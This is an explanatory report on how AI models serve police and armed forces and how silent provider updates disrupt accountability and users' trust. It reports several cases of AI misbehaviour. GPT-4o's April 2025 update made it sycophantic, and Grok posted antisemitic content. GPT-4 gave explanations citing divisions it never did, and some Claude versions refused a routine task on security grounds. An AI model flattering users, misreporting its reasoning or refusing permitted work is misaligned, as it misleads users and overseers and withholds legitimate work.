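# AI models in policing, surveillance and military decisions, and why changes to them matter for trust and accountability

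## What it means for police and armed forces to depend on an AI model

Police forces, surveillance agencies and armed forces now use AI models for tasks such as matching a face in a video still to a custody photograph, drafting an officer's report, or sorting satellite images and intercepted signals into a list of possible targets. Outside companies usually build these models and can alter them remotely after the sale, which makers of rifles or handcuffs cannot do with their products. How much this matters depends on who can alter the models and how much of the work depends on them.

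### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a trained system that turns an input into an output. To train it, a developer runs a very large number of examples through the software and adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are as intended. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. A face-matching model turns each photograph into a string of numbers and scores how similar two strings are. A large language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, takes in text and produces text in response.

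Police officers use a deployed system, not just a model. The system includes the model, the standing instructions that precede every request, the filters that block some requests and answers, the search tools that supply documents, the settings, and the routing that sends a request to one model or another. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI companies disclose changes, sorts changes to such systems by layer. Some affect the model itself, through further training or through compression that makes it cheaper to run. Others affect the instructions, filters, search tools and routing around it, or the surface, as when a chat product switches models in the middle of a conversation. From here on, "update" means any such change made after the system has entered use.

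British police use a national face-search system that offers a possible match only when the similarity score passes a set threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found that at the existing threshold the algorithm would produce more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. The threshold was raised in November 2024, and both false and successful matches fell. Later that month, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, lowered it again after feedback from operational users, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Changing the threshold can change whether the same photograph produces a candidate, even when the model stays the same.

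### Three ways to get a model

The company that trains and serves a model is its provider, and the institution that uses it is the deployer. What the deployer controls depends on how it gets the model.

The simplest way for police or armed forces to use an AI model is to call the provider's service over a network. The model runs in a data centre, and the provider keeps the weights and can change anything on its side of the connection. The deployer's main control is its choice of which model name to call. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier, while an alias is a stable product name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. Choosing a snapshot and staying on it is called pinning. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered versioned identifiers of some kind, but only five documented one that a customer could pin, and only two published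 a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

Police and armed forces also often get a model through a middleman, such as a cloud company that hosts another firm's model or a police supplier that builds a product on top of one. Axon (2026), the American maker of Tasers and body cameras, advertises an assistant that joins "the latest AI models" to a police agency's own records. Keeping to the latest models means that the model inside the product will change over time. A force that buys such a product may have a contract with only one of the two companies that can change it.

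A second arrangement puts a copy of the system inside a government network. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon that runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure. OpenAI commits to keeping data inside that environment and not training its public or commercial models on it. The announcement does not say who decides when a new version replaces the old one, and the location of the servers does not settle this. A government that owns the network can in principle block an update, but its right to do so depends on the contract, and it needs people to test each version to know when to do so. The provider can still decline to supply the next version.

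An institution can also hold a model's weights itself, either by training its own model or by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The model then stays the same until the institution changes it. Abraham and Bucknall excluded open-weight models without a hosted service from their study because unannounced changes by a provider are a problem with hosted models. The Pentagon had its own models before it turned to commercial ones. James Mazol, its deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, has called them "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere.

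Most buyers understandably prefer to rent, because independence of this sort costs money and keeps an institution behind the leading companies. An institution that holds the weights also has to do its own testing and repairs. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Mazol has also described secure computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges, since it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

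### How far adoption has gone

Face matching is the oldest of these uses in British policing and the easiest to count. Officers send an image from a security camera, phone or doorbell to a trained operator, who compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* states that every force in England and Wales does this. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, counted 252,798 such searches in 2024, and the figure has since passed 300,000 a year. Live matching, in which cameras check passers-by against a watchlist, scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024. The Home Office plans to increase the number of vans with this equipment from 10 to 50 and spend £115 million over three years on AI for policing, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*.

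Report drafting is newer, and the figures on its use are less reliable. Axon's Draft One writes a first version of an officer's report from body-camera audio. DonanımHaber's Turkish news item *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* gives the company's own figures of 600 American police departments and 600,000 reports. The use of intelligence search is even harder to count, partly because it comes as a feature of other products. For instance, Axon's assistant helps officers research a case within software that many of them already use.

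The largest deployment with published figures is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal to commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok from Starshield AI on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Claude was due to join them, but a dispute over contract terms kept it out.

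Mazol told a conference that 1.7 million of about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors had used the GenAI.mil portal by late September 2026, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher count from the Pentagon's top AI official at almost the same time, and the two cannot both be right unless the officials were counting different things. Mazol's estimate that half a million people use the tools "pretty much every day" is probably a better measure of reliance, because having logged in once is weak evidence of it, especially when staff were ordered to do so. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) quotes a message in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to adopt the portal at once and wrote that "AI should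 be in your battle rhythm every single day".

Officials present the portal as an office tool. The department's release on ChatGPT Mil lists document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. That description may become outdated, because Mazol also said the department will put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

### Assistance and critical roles

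Asking whether the work could go on if the model disappeared tomorrow is a better test of dependence than counting users. If staff would complain and take longer, the model is giving assistance, but if the institution could not carry on the function at short notice, the model has a critical role. The same test applies to a model that stays in place but changes so much that nobody can safely rely on it.

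Most of what GenAI.mil does today looks like assistance, and few people would be unable to do their jobs without it. A contracting officer, for example, could still write a contract. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained that the portal could not work inside an email inbox and was far less useful than the commercial product the official paid for at home.

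A force can come to depend on an AI model without anyone deciding that it should. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office moved GAMECHANGER, its tool for searching defence policy, onto GenAI.mil. The office scheduled the old application to close on 26 June, when users would have only a trial version of the replacement. The full version was due later in the summer. Policy search is a modest function, but dependence usually grows like this, as the old way of doing the job ends and its staff move on.

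The Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, marks possible targets, and proposes which weapon to assign to each. Harper reported that more than 100,000 people use it, twice as many as in January 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Stanley also said it replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. One Army corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

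If that comparison is even roughly right, Maven fails the test, because the other 1,980 people are not available to take over the work. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reports Palantir's position that humans select and approve every target. But those officers still depend on Maven, since they would have no other way to find targets at that pace. Maven is a platform, however, and the Pentagon can replace the models inside it if it has time. A planned replacement over several months is much easier to manage than losing a model overnight, and the Pentagon spent months in 2026 moving its classified work off Claude.

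Police face matching falls somewhere in between, and the evidence is mixed. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports figures that Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, obtained under freedom-of-information law. They show that the force identified 10,431 suspects from images in the year to March 2025. Software accounted for 2,126 of them and people for the rest, so the force could lose the software and still make most of its identifications. But Kathryn Stone, an inspector of constabulary, says that officers "no longer need to compare images manually". Both can be true for now, but if a force stops practising manual comparison, software that was a convenience will become critical within some years.

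### Accountability to whom

Police and armed forces arrest and kill people, so somebody has to be able to hold them to account. Their dependence on an AI model therefore raises more than the business continuity concerns an insurer would have. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament or an inspectorate. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough under this definition, because publication alone does not oblige the actor to answer questions.

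*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a review of face searching by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, is a recent example of an oversight body holding police to account. The Home Secretary commissioned the review, and inspectors examined how forces used the technology and issued 16 recommendations. But an oversight body can only judge conduct that the police can reconstruct. Forces often lacked the records to show how well they used face search, and the inspectors could not establish whether the known bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

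Such a gap matters more when an institution has coercive power. A customer who distrusts a bank's software can change banks, but a person whom the police stop or arrest, or a family living beside a building on a target list, has no such choice. They may never learn that a model contributed to the decision. After Thames Valley Police's software wrongly matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, officers arrested him at his home in Southampton, 100 miles away, the New Statesman reported. He says he has never visited Milton Keynes. Some harm, such as that done by a military strike, also cannot be reversed. Because people in these situations cannot opt out and often have no remedy afterwards, they have little protection except the institution's duty to explain itself.

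That duty depends on the institution knowing what its tool was doing on the day in question. A chief constable or a general answers to the forum, but the company that can alter the tool usually does not. It is unclear how the institution can fulfil the duty if it does not notice that the tool has changed, or notices but has no power to object.

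## How and why a deployed model's behaviour changes

A chief constable who has to explain what a tool did last March needs to know whether it has changed since. This can be hard to find out, because a provider can alter a deployed system in many places, often for ordinary reasons such as fixing a fault or cutting costs, and usually keeps the product's name the same. It also matters whether a change affects the model or another of the layers Abraham and Bucknall describe, because a customer who pins a snapshot keeps the same model but may still get new filters or instructions around it.

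### Changes to the model

The deepest changes come from further training. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a chatbot gets its abilities from a first round of training, which takes months for the largest models and costs too much to repeat. Developers then regularly adjust its behaviour through a cheaper kind of training called fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress abilities the model already has. A model's abilities should therefore stay much the same from month to month while its behaviour varies a good deal.

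OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts. In about a year, it released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each update could combine many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

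Compression also changes the model. One method, called quantization, stores the weights at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits. The rounding can alter some answers, but customers seldom learn how much rounding a company has done. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI stated the precision for each model. Together AI and another host, Groq, both serve gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. A police supplier that moved from one host to the other could get different answers from nominally the same model.

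### Changes around the model

Providers can change a model's behaviour much faster by editing what surrounds the weights than by changing the weights themselves, for instance by reducing the computing time the model may spend on an answer. An assistant that summarises case files will give a different summary if its search tool starts returning different files. Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not, so a GPT-5 model may answer a question through OpenAI's service but refuse it through Azure. A stricter filter could make the tool useless for much of the work of a detective who investigates sexual or violent crime.

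Some of these changes happen by accident. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected its model Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Routing errors affected up to 16% of requests, and another fault inserted stray characters into the output. Customers were still calling the same model in the same way, so they would have seen nothing on their side to explain the change.

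A model's behaviour can also depend on how it is accessed. Most large providers offer both a chatbot and a programming interface, or API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The two may run different versions with different instructions and filters. Seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer both, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. An inspector who tests the public chatbot therefore cannot safely assume that a police product built on the same company's API would behave the same way.

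### Aliases and retirement

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered an alias called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Using DeepSeek's release notes, Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases under that alias in nineteen months. A developer who wrote a program using the alias in May 2024 and left it unchanged would have had no reason to notice the new releases. With one of them, V2.5, DeepSeek also switched "deepseek-coder", its alias for programming work, to the same new model, so customers who had chosen a specialist model got a combined one.

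DeepSeek disclosed these changes in public release notes. Aliases are convenient because customers get improvements without rewriting their software. Google documents that its automatic alias always points to the latest stable version of Gemini, and Anthropic also changes which versions its aliases point to over time. But a police force can learn from a release note only that something has changed, not whether the new version still summarises interviews as the old one did. A force that bought the tool through a supplier may not know that there is an alias to watch.

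Pinning a snapshot delays the change but rarely prevents it permanently, because providers eventually retire old versions. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept snapshots available for only a few months. The retirement date can also depend on which company serves the model. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, retired one of its models eleven months before Amazon's retirement date for it.

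A customer who has pinned a version can choose when to test the replacement, within the notice period. But all the changes since the pinned version arrive together. If the replacement makes a new kind of mistake, the customer has to work out which of perhaps a dozen changes caused it, and may have no access to the versions in between.

### Why the effects are hard to predict

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find and edit the code that does a particular job. A trained model uses the same weights to translate a text, add numbers and summarise a witness statement, so an adjustment meant for one task can affect the others. Developers also adjust the weights indirectly, by choosing examples and ratings that the training software uses to search for weights that score well. The resulting model may score well for reasons nobody intended, such as because it flatters the people who give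 the ratings.

Testing catches some of this, but an average score can hide new mistakes. Suppose that an old version answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and a new version answers 920. The new version may have corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones. Or it may have corrected 100 mistakes and got 80 questions wrong that the old version answered correctly. These 80 cases are regressions, and anyone whose work depends on them is worse off even though the score has gone up. Chishti and colleagues cite 2024 research by Jessica Echterhoff and others, which found that updating a language model could improve its overall performance and still make individual cases worse.

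### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to measure such changes, now three years old, is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, on four tasks. On one task, saying whether a number was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. On another, writing computer code, the share of GPT-4's answers that would run directly fell from 52% to 10%.

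Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the figures did not support many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. All 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100% without doing any arithmetic. They ran the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In their view, all four versions were about equally bad at the task, and OpenAI's fine-tuning had only changed which answer they guessed.

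The code result had a similar weakness, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the code itself was correct. The June version had started adding ordinary text around its code, perhaps to make its answers more helpful, and they would not run with that text included.

*Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a later paper by the same team, tested primes and composites together and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 84% to 51%. If about half the numbers were prime, 51% is roughly what a model would get by always giving the same answer, which fits the critics' explanation of the June version. The 84% for March fits it less well. Part of the difference may come from how the two teams chose their composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas the examples in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* include 16,450, which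 is obviously even. The March version may have recognised easy composites and guessed at the rest.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as reasoning. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the prime numbers to try, stated that none of them divided 19,997, and correctly concluded that it was prime. Chen and colleagues counted these steps as correct. They checked only eight numbers by hand, and the March version got seven of them right. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the model had listed the divisions without performing any. They accepted that the line between doing a calculation and pretending to do one is unclear.

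Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but they also pointed out that a change in behaviour can disrupt a user's work just as badly. If a police records system expects a bare list of names and the model begins to add a polite introduction, the import may fail even though every name is correct. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. For most institutions, it is more useful to know whether the new version still does their particular task.

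The study also contains a plausible example of a change in one behaviour showing up as a fault in another. Chen and colleagues attributed part of GPT-4's fall in accuracy on prime numbers to the model working through problems step by step less often when asked. In June it often replied only yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but doubted that it explained much of the fall, because the earlier steps had contained no real checking.

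### What later tests have added

Later tests have covered newer models, but some of the evidence is thin. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming tasks to seven versions of Claude, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each task three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between versions, but output that had to follow a strict format was much less stable. Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in the wrong programming language, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested information. For one task, three of the newer versions cited security and returned an empty result, though Haiku 3.5 had answered it.

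These results match the 2023 finding that format and willingness to answer can change while the underlying skill does not. But the comparison mixes successive versions of one model with models of different sizes, and someone who moves from a small model to a large one has switched products. Chishti and colleagues also saw a piece of Sonnet 4's database code pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suggested that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it. That is possible, but they found that the same prompt could give a passing result in one run and a failing result in another, so chance could also explain the difference.

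They also say that GPT-4 began producing less runnable code without any change of version, which is misleading. Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered separately. A customer using an alias would have seen the change under the same model name, but a customer pinned to the March snapshot would have kept the old behaviour until OpenAI withdrew that snapshot. Other researchers have since developed cheaper ways to detect changes from outside.

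### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that an update can go wrong even when the provider tests it. OpenAI released it to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they seemed to want to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to improve the model, including better use of users' feedback, of what ChatGPT remembered about them, and of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the combined changes also weakened its main reward signal, which had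 been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and nobody outside it could rerun the training to check.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks before releasing the update. Results on its standard tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. Those with the new version seemed to like it. But such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn those ratings, so a version that had learned to please people was likely to do well.

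Some expert testers said before release that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related issues, but none of its release tests measured it. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. They released the model, and the company later called this the wrong decision.

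OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version and decided by Sunday that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, staff edited the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem quickly because it required no new training. On Monday they started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old version and controlled every copy in use.

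OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. An update to it therefore reaches a great many people before anyone has used it for long. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little detail. A user who noticed a difference on Friday would have had little information to explain it.

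OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. These changes are sensible, but tests for sycophancy won't detect other problems. The company conceded that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use would help to reveal subtler problems. Relying on real-world use in this way may be acceptable for a consumer product that the company can roll back within a day. It is much less acceptable when an intelligence analyst is asking the model whether the evidence supports a theory about a target, since a sycophantic model would tend to agree with the theory.

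### Grok in July 2025

Two months later, another company's chatbot changed overnight without retraining. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who tag it in posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the explanation xAI gave a few days later.

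According to xAI, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it updated code that ran before the model received a request. The update added a set of old instructions that the company had stopped using, but the language model had not changed. The next morning staff saw the offensive posts and began to test the instructions to find which ones had caused them. They blamed three passages. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

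None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews. xAI said that when a thread already contained extremist posts, an instruction to match its tone led Grok to write similar ones, and that this outweighed its instructions to behave responsibly. The same lines might have done little harm in a friendly discussion about football, so a tester who didn't try them on hostile threads could easily have missed the problem. xAI disabled the chatbot on the afternoon of 8 July, about 16 hours after the update, then deleted the old instructions and reran the threads that had set off the posts.

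In a later letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, the company's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple". That explanation is incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The worst posts came within hours of the code update, which supports xAI's view that the update set them off. But the deliberate change pushed Grok in the same direction and may have contributed. Someone must also have written the old instructions for Grok.

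Grok's instructions had also caused problems twice earlier that year. In February users found that it had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change, which it said an employee had made without understanding the company's values. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about subjects such as baseball. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without review. In July, by xAI's account, the harmful instructions came in through a change to other code, so reviewing direct edits to the instructions does not necessarily keep harmful ones out.

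On 14 July, six days after xAI disabled the chatbot, the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the announcement (CDAO, 2025), the office was already supplying generative AI models through other military software, including the Maven Smart System. The announcement did not cover how the department would test or approve updates.

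The episode shows why approving a model's weights is not enough. The weights were the same on 8 July as on 7 July, so a test comparing them would have found nothing wrong. The episode is not evidence that a military version of Grok would have behaved the same way, because the Pentagon was not buying the bot that posts on X, and xAI said no other service using its models had been affected.

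## How updates mislead the officers and analysts who rely on a system

An officer who uses the same tool every day learns when to trust it. For example, the operator of a face-search system may notice that it works well on front-on photographs and badly on faces in profile. After a few months, she accepts front-on matches quickly and spends longer on profile matches. Researchers call her idea of how the tool behaves a mental model. Her reliance is calibrated if she trusts the tool as much as its reliability warrants.

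An update can suddenly make that picture wrong. Suppose the new version handles profiles better but has begun to mistake one teenager for another in front-on photographs. The operator will keep checking profile matches, which are now mostly right, and will accept some front-on matches that are wrong. She is unlikely to find out soon, because people discover a tool's mistakes mainly in the cases they check, and she stopped checking front-on photographs months ago.

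In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI system could disrupt users' mental models of it and sharply reduce the accuracy of the decisions they made with it (cited in Hatherley, 2025, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*). Accuracy returned to its earlier level once users had relearned how the system behaved. A temporary drop may be tolerable in many jobs, but police and soldiers cannot undo every decision they make during it. If updates arrive faster than users can relearn, accuracy may never fully recover. DeepSeek, for example, released ten versions under one alias, about two months apart.

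### Update opacity

Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, calls the underlying problem update opacity. It occurs when even an expert who inspects a system cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Suppose a system rates an intercepted phone call as low priority in March and, after an update, rates the same call as high priority in April. The analyst has to decide whether the update corrected an error or introduced one.

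Many modern models are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they get from input to output. An analyst can still work with one if she knows from experience how often it is right and on what sort of material, but an update makes that experience unreliable.

Black boxes also raise what philosophers call the reconciliation problem. A user who disagrees with a system she cannot question does not know how much to change her mind. One proposed answer is to defer to whichever is more reliable, but Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which one is. A system may outperform human experts across the whole population but do worse than them in one community, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other.

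After an update, the analyst may have to weigh her own judgment and the outputs of two versions of the system. The newer version may be worse on her current case even if it is better on average. Hatherley expects some users to defer to the newer version because they are tired or assume that newer means better.

Copies of a system can also diverge. If two police forces buy the same product and each retrains it on local data, an officer who transfers between them may get different answers to the same question.

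One objection to Hatherley's argument is that people change their minds too. A pathologist may give different advice from one year to the next, and official guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that such changes cause trouble. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors became confused and distrustful when the advice on protective equipment kept changing without clear reasons.

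But he argues that a change in software is more worrying than a pathologist changing her mind, because a colleague can ask the pathologist why she changed it. Small updates can also change a model's answers dramatically, and one model can influence millions of decisions at once. Its users tend to rely on automated advice when they should be looking for evidence themselves.

A large language model will give a reason for its output when asked, but that reason may not describe what led to the output. GPT-4, for instance, explained an answer by listing divisions it had not performed. The current version of a model also normally has no access to the workings of the version it replaced, so it cannot explain how the two differ.

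### Measuring what an update disrupts

Bansal and colleagues proposed a simple measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned. The compatibility score is the share of the cases that the old version got right which the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new version gets 930, including 870 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, and compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, is 870 ÷ 900, or 96.7%. The new version has corrected 60 of the old version's 100 mistakes and made 30 new ones, all in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

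The final decisions can get worse even when both figures look good. For example, users who knew exactly which kinds of case the old version got wrong could check those 100 cases by hand, correct them all and end up with no errors. If they keep the same habits after the update, they will check 60 cases that no longer need it and miss all 30 new mistakes.

Real users are never this well calibrated, so the update would harm them less. Users who accepted every output without checking would benefit, because their errors would fall from 100 to 70. An update can therefore do more harm when an institution's staff know the tool well.

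The score does not show which cases the new mistakes affect. It would be 96.7% whether thirty mistakes were scattered at random or all involved one ethnic group. Chance also affects the score. A language model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next could score below 100% against itself, so a tester would need to measure that variation first.

Hatherley adds that testers can calculate the score only if they know the right answers, and that doctors have no agreed test for some conditions, such as sepsis. Intelligence analysts often have the same problem, because they may never learn whether the system correctly identified a man on a target list.

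Developers can try to keep compatibility high, but this tends to reduce the overall improvement. In the example, a version that kept all 900 correct answers might get only 910 right in total instead of 930. That version would be worse for users who check every output, but it could be better for users who have stopped checking the cases that the old version handled well.

### Telling users what has changed

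Hatherley does not think any existing remedy is sufficient. Some software tries to explain a model's output, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it most. These explanations are approximations, and research he cites found that they could look reassuring even when the model was untrained. They also cover only the current version of the model. Hatherley would like tools that explain why a system gave one answer last month and another today, but researchers have given these little attention. Their explanations would also be approximations, and busy users would have one more thing to read.

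Developers could issue an update card with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known biases. This would be an improvement, since many developers neglect to revise their documentation. But a card describes general tendencies, and an officer needs to know whether to believe a particular match. Developers are also unlikely to keep the cards up to date if they update the system every other day.

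Testing each version before release is essential, but it does not solve the problem. Hatherley points out that a test can show that the system has improved without showing that people make better decisions with it.

He suggests that the best model for high-stakes work may often be one simple enough for its users to follow, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions. Such models are sometimes less accurate, though researchers dispute how often. A small loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if users adapted to updates faster. A simple model might suit a risk score based on a dozen facts about a suspect, but it is little help with face matching or report drafting, where the leading systems are far too complex for anyone to follow.

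*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) treats the problem as one of access to information. Sometimes nobody recorded the change. Sometimes the record sits in technical documents that the user cannot find or has no time to read. Even when she reads it, she may be unable to use it because engineers wrote it for other engineers.

If a provider announces every change to a model, users will miss the few that matter, but if it announces none, they will keep trusting the system for reasons that may no longer hold. Stopping updates altogether does not work either, because new cameras, a different population or new habits can make the cases a model processes unlike those it was trained on. Researchers call this dataset shift, and it can make an unchanged model less accurate.

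Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change when it is large enough to affect how they ought to rely on the system. The provider first defines correct functioning for a particular use, which may include accuracy, resistance to changing conditions and effective human oversight, each with a method of measurement. A rule L then uses all the measurements at time t, written m(t), to assign the system one of a few levels, T(t) = L(m(t)).

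Their toy example measures only accuracy and sets the boundaries between levels at 68% and 90%. A fall across a boundary is a reason to reassess or withdraw the system. Smaller changes leave it in service, but users should still hear about those that matter to their work. A separate set of thresholds is used to identify these changes.

Whether a provider warns users about an update can depend on what it measures. In the 1,000-case example, accuracy rose from 90% to 93%, so a provider that tracked only accuracy would have no reason to warn anyone about the 30 new mistakes. To detect them, it would also have to measure compatibility. Ferrario and Hatherley say that providers must justify their measurements and thresholds case by case. That is reasonable for a general framework, but it leaves a good deal to the judgment of the provider, which may not want to worry its customers.

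### Scores and thresholds in face matching

The problem is easiest to see in face matching, where the operator sees a candidate only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold excludes more wrong candidates but also more right ones.

Testers measure both effects. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person.

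A threshold is meaningful only for the algorithm that produces the scores. A score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that two photographs show the same person, and another company's software might give the same pair 0.6. The National Physical Laboratory notes in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

Two facial recognition algorithms that British police have used gave very different test results at the same threshold. NEC's algorithm produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher against a watchlist of 178,000 photographs, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Cognitec's algorithm, used in the Police National Database, had a false-positive rate of 32.6% at 0.70 against a similar number of photographs. Computer Weekly describes NEC's scale as running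 from zero to one, and Cognitec's appears similar, so a technician who replaced one algorithm with the other could easily leave the old threshold in place.

An invented example shows how this could affect live face matching in a street. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people a day who are on no watchlist and 5 who are. With the old algorithm and a threshold of 0.80, 0.1% of the people on no watchlist set off an alert, which makes 10 false alerts a day. The system also recognises 4 of the 5 people on a watchlist, so 4 of its 14 alerts, or 29%, are correct.

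The supplier then installs a better algorithm, which tends to give every pair of faces a higher score, and nobody changes the threshold. The system now recognises all 5 wanted people, but 1% of innocent passers-by also set off alerts, or 100 a day. Only 5 of the 105 alerts are correct, or about 5%. An officer who still expects more than a quarter of alerts to be genuine will stop many innocent people. Raising the threshold to, say, 0.88 might bring false alerts back to 10 a day without missing any of the wanted people, but someone has to know that the new algorithm needs a higher threshold.

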